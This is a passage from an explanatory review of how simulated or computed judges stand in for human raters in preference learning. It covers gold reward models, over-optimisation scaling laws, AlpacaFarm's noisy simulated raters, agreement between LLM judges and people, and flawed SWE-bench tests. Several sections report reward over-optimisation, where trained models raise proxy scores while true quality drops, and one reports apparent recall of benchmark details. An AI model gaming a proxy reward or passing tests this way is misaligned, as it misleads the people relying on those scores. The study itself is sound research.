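A rater who overvalues an action by 2 points may lead the agent to choose it over an action that is up to 2 points better. The agent can repeat the mistake whenever it meets the same situation, so the bound divides by 1 − γ to account for the repetitions. The total loss is at most 20 points at γ = 0.9 and at most 200 at γ = 0.99. If the situation comes up only once in an episode, the loss is at most 2, so the bound can be very loose. The theorem also assumes single-step segments, labels that always match the rater's beliefs, and a trained agent whose choices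 are consistent with every label.

In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues varied the labeller's belief about the agent's abilities. The best agents typically came from beliefs close to the theoretical ideal, and assuming an optimal agent was often a mistake. In a study with people, they used simple priming to change raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities, and the raters' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. Beliefs therefore affect the labels people give, though significance alone doesn't show that the effect is large.

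A human rater is harder to simulate because a person who has watched the agent improve may change their answer to the same pair, and the new answer may be the right one for the improved agent.

### What knowledge changes

In the delivery game, showing people the return closed at most about half of the gap between them and the idealised labeller. If ignorance were the only difference, people who could see the return should have agreed with the labeller almost every time. Knowing the return can prevent mistakes in adding up rewards and remove uncertainty about parts of the reward that a video doesn't show, but it does not stop people caring about where a segment leads or whether the agent can safely repeat what it did. Raters could be wrong about both, but more accurate information about the return would not correct them.

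Instructions can also change the criterion people use, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this helps people express their goals more clearly without changing those goals. That is plausible in a game where the researchers supplied the goals. In a real task, raters would have to score segments by rewards nobody has written down, and a rule they often disagree with could hide what they want. The researchers also suggest collecting labels under both criteria, since return-based labels rank outcomes and regret-based labels rank decisions.

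## Language-model studies with a simulated or computed judge

Most text has no built-in score like the one researchers can hide from the learner in a robot simulator or video game. For example, someone who asks how to improve their handwriting may want a practice schedule, encouragement or a single tip, and nobody has written a formula that picks the better of two replies. Researchers who want to study preference learning in language models without paying for human labels therefore need a substitute for the target reward.

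Some studies train a reward model on human labels and then treat its scores as the truth. This "gold" model matches the target perfectly, but only because its own scores define the target. Other studies prompt a language model to judge as a person would, which gives an estimate of what people want. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the target by checking each answer, if someone has already written the correct answers or tests.

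### A reward model in the role of the human

A language model that trains too long on a reward model's scores can get worse at its task while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and measuring it takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human labellers with a gold model:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons.
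2. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

The gold model is therefore an idealised labeller, like the programs in the robot studies.

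The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would typically write. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed the curve

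gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score starts at 0, peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the term in brackets was α − β ln d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Those 60 times as many samples increase d by only 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2.

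Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores, but error-free labels did not prevent over-optimisation. The proxies had learned from a limited set of answers, and optimisation produced answers unlike those in the set. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

This set-up leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. Human labels may not reflect what people want, because labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. A gold model trained on such labels inherits the mistake, and the experiment counts it as correct. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family, GPT-3, so the gold model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than a person would be. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*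 (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

### Two extensions from 2026

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 labels and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each trained proxy. This peak rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of labels. Over the whole range, √(ln M) increases only from 2.53 to 3.55. The largest draw from a normal distribution grows similarly with the number of draws, and Aouad and colleagues argue that optimising a learned reward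 is similar to picking the best of many such draws using comparisons.

They also repeated the experiment with labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6 per cent of which differed from the error-free labels. The same curve explained 95 per cent of the variation in the smallest proxy's results, compared with 99 per cent for error-free labels. The general shape doesn't seem to depend on perfect labels. But this noise follows the formula the proxies use to interpret labels, and the researchers left tests with human preferences to future work.

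Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the method to creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on the gold judge's labels and used the smaller judges' preferences to train language models to write stories.

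Judges that wrote out their reasoning before each verdict matched the gold labels more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the language models trained by the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not explain the difference. But even among versions of a single judge, an earlier one that was right 79.2 per cent of the time trained a better language model than a later one that was right 82.3 per cent. As with the trained raters in the delivery game, closer agreement with the target did not guarantee better training.

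It is unclear whether readers would rank these writers as the gold judge did. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the quick judges' writers in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories that a quick judge's writer produced at its peak rating began with the same line. A person who read several of these stories would notice the repetition, which a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect across prompts.

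A gold model is good enough for testing an algorithm because it provides a fixed, known target for text, as a benchmark's reward function does for robots. There is little evidence on whether results from gold models predict results with people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation were synthetic, and its own more realistic test used GPT-4o to imitate people. If a gold model supplies the training signal for a real product, people have still done the labelling, at an earlier stage.

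### Thirteen simulated raters and a coin

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to imitate human raters closely enough to predict the results of using real ones. They first gave GPT-4 a single fixed prompt asking it to choose the better of two answers. Its choices matched the majority of three crowd workers 65 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for another crowd worker.

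But GPT-4 was much more consistent than people. A single human label differed from the majority of three others about 35 per cent of the time, while the figure for GPT-4 was 10 per cent. Dubois and colleagues added variation in two ways:

- They built a pool of 13 simulated raters from three language models, with different prompts and examples. One rater had instructions to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones.
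- They replaced half of the labels with coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the original label by luck, so this reverses 25 per cent of the labels.

The pool disagreed with its own majority 26 per cent of the time without the coin tosses and 43 per cent with them.

This variation changed the results of training. With human labels, optimising harder against the reward model improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse. The noisy pool reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 judge did not. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated how long it is safe to optimise. With GPT-4 labels, best-of-1,024 sampling also looked much better than PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but PPO did better with human labels.

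Most of the effect came from the reversed labels. The 13 raters alone did not cause a decline, but GPT-4 with added noise did. Dubois and colleagues tried error rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent and chose 25 because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. The match with human results on this point therefore partly results from that choice, and does not independently confirm that people err at that rate.

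Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even with error-free labels, so noise cannot be the only cause. One likely reason their results differ from those of Dubois and colleagues is the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were all smaller than the gold model, and some were tiny. Dubois and colleagues' reward model had 7 billion parameters, and it may have imitated a consistent judge well enough to avoid a decline at the levels of optimisation they tested. If so, experiments with a noise-free judge are most misleading when the reward model can easily imitate that judge.

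### Predicting with one judge and training with another

Dubois and colleagues compared six methods to test whether their simulator could predict rankings. Four learn from preferences, so the researchers ran each twice, once with labels from the noisy pool and once with human labels. The simulated raters, without the added noise, evaluated the models trained on the noisy pool's labels, and people evaluated the models trained on human labels. The other two methods use only example answers, so the simulated raters and the people evaluated the same models. The score was the win rate, the percentage of prompts on which the evaluator preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

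| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on the best of several answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Training on 52,000 example answers, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Training on 10,000 example answers, no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Training only on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Only the fourth and fifth methods change places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The paper's main figure is 0.98, but that includes existing models such as GPT-4, which the researchers evaluated but did not train, and most of these were easy to rank because their quality differed so much. Even 0.94 is much higher than the correlations for the walking-robot methods with scripted and crowd labels. It may slightly overstate the simulator's agreement with humans, because the researchers did not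 run human evaluations of two further methods that had done badly in development.

The simulator was less accurate about absolute scores. It put PPO 8 points too low and GPT-4 9 points too high. The best strength for the penalty on moving away from the original model was also different with human labels. A researcher could therefore use the simulator to choose a method but would still need human labels to tune it.

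Dubois and colleagues also asked whether simulated labels could replace human ones in training a model for real use. People evaluated the results:

| Source of the training labels for PPO | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 simulated raters | 43% |

The noisy pool better predicted what would happen with human labellers, but training on its labels did not improve the model. GPT-4's consistent labels had given a false picture of over-optimisation, yet training on them produced about half the improvement that human labels did. A single simulated labeller is therefore unlikely to be the best choice for both purposes, because predicting results with people requires copying their inconsistency, while providing a good training signal requires removing it.

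### How well model judges agree with people

Later studies have measured agreement between language models and people on many kinds of text. In *TaP* (2025), people and language models compared two answers to each of 300 prompts and chose the better one or called a tie. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether an answer broke a specific rule, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive.

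| Study | Agreement among people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, better answer | 66%, one rater with a majority | 65%, with a majority |
| *TaP*, better answer | close to 80% | around 80%, at most 90% |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, broken rules | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasiveness | 56.0% | 72.0%, with a majority |

Agreement is highest where a written rule determines the answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) similarly found that both people and the model judge agreed most on the one task that had an external target.

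The two figures in the last row are not comparable, so they do not show that a language model judges persuasiveness better than people do. One measures the model's agreement with a majority of people, and the other measures people's agreement with one another. If each rater has a 67 per cent chance of choosing the argument that most people find more persuasive, two raters will agree with each other only 56 per cent of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Most of the 16-point gap could therefore come from the difference between the two measures.

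*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) avoids this problem by holding out one of three human raters and comparing both that rater and the model with the other two. On two sets of questions in Indic languages, model judges were further from the human scores than the held-out rater was. In a similar comparison in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, however, the model agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the held-out rater did in 84.1 per cent of cases. Whether a model can replace one more human rater thus depends on the task.

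Whether a model can replace people also depends on which people it would replace. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with crowd workers on texts from 14 research papers. It measured their agreement with human coders using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average agreement was low for both groups, but higher for the models (0.329) than for the crowd workers (0.199).

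Expert judgements can be harder to match. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts rated each of 100 samples. One language model agreed with the expert majority only half the time. A majority vote of three models agreed 69.2 per cent of the time (±9.4 points).

People do not always agree with their own earlier judgements either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat comparisons of two answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had originally found one answer only slightly better.

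People's inconsistent answers limit what we can learn from an agreement rate. Suppose a person has a stable preference on every pair but expresses it correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Their answers in two sessions would match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that knew their preferences perfectly would agree with the answers from one session only 80 per cent of the time. A judge that always preferred longer answers might reach a similar rate if most of the better answers were long, but it would be a much worse source of training labels.

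Agreement between models doesn't resolve this doubt, because models can share a bias. In *TaP*, the models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, well above the rate among people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. The 2026 paper also lists known biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position or because the judge wrote it.

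### Answers that a program can check

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against a stored solution, and it can check code by running tests. Nobody needs to compare two answers, and the program doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. The circularity argument therefore doesn't apply, and the program can supply the training signal itself.

To train their reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues had a judge with 4 billion parameters make eight attempts, for each pair of stories, to say which one the gold judge preferred. A program gave 1 point for a verdict that matched the stored label and 0 otherwise. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for that pair more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If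 all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the pair provides no training signal.

This raised the judge's accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. Training it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning raised accuracy only to 64.7 per cent. The program had full access to the target and needed no human rater. But the target was the gold judge's opinion, which matched the Reddit votes only 79 per cent of the time, so the program could check an answer perfectly and still reward the wrong one if the gold judge was wrong.

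### When the tests are wrong

It is difficult to write tests that check exactly whether code works, even though software tests might seem a more objective target. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, illustrates this. Each problem comes from a reported fault in a public Python project. The language model receives the report and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. Its solution must pass tests that failed before the repair and tests that check that nothing else has broken.

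The benchmark had already gone through careful human review. Experts examined 1,699 problems, three to a problem, to remove those with unsuitable tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems, or 82 of the 138:

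- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests used a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned. A solution that worked but used a different name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description had not asked for. In one case, the original repair had fixed three faults, but the description covered only one of them.
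- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

The auditors selected problems that a model often failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4 per cent. If every other problem were sound, the share would still be 16.4 per cent (82 of 500).

Such tests always give the same result for the same code, but they can still be wrong. They check whether a solution does what their author expected, which may be more or less than the description asks for. Human raters could approve code that looks right but does not run. A test suite catches that error, but it can reject a correct solution that its author did not foresee.

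OpenAI audited a benchmark for evaluating models, but a flawed test would also do harm in training. Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at the "get_annotation" problem. All eight repair the fault, but only one happens to use the expected name. The tests give that attempt 1 point and the other seven 0. Training then teaches the model to guess the name and discourages seven correct solutions. More attempts would not correct this error, because the tests would score them the same way.

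A pass can also be misleading, because it may reflect memory as well as skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess at which version of the software had introduced it, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had information from the release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

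Of the judges in these studies, only the checking program can completely replace human raters during training, because it computes the target from stored answers or tests. It also suits experiments on an algorithm, because these work with any fixed target. But its results can predict human approval only to the extent that people care about what it checks. Code that passes every test may still be hard to read or maintain. People also remain responsible for the tests, and in SWE-bench Verified, finding flaws in them took far more expert work per problem than comparing two answers does.
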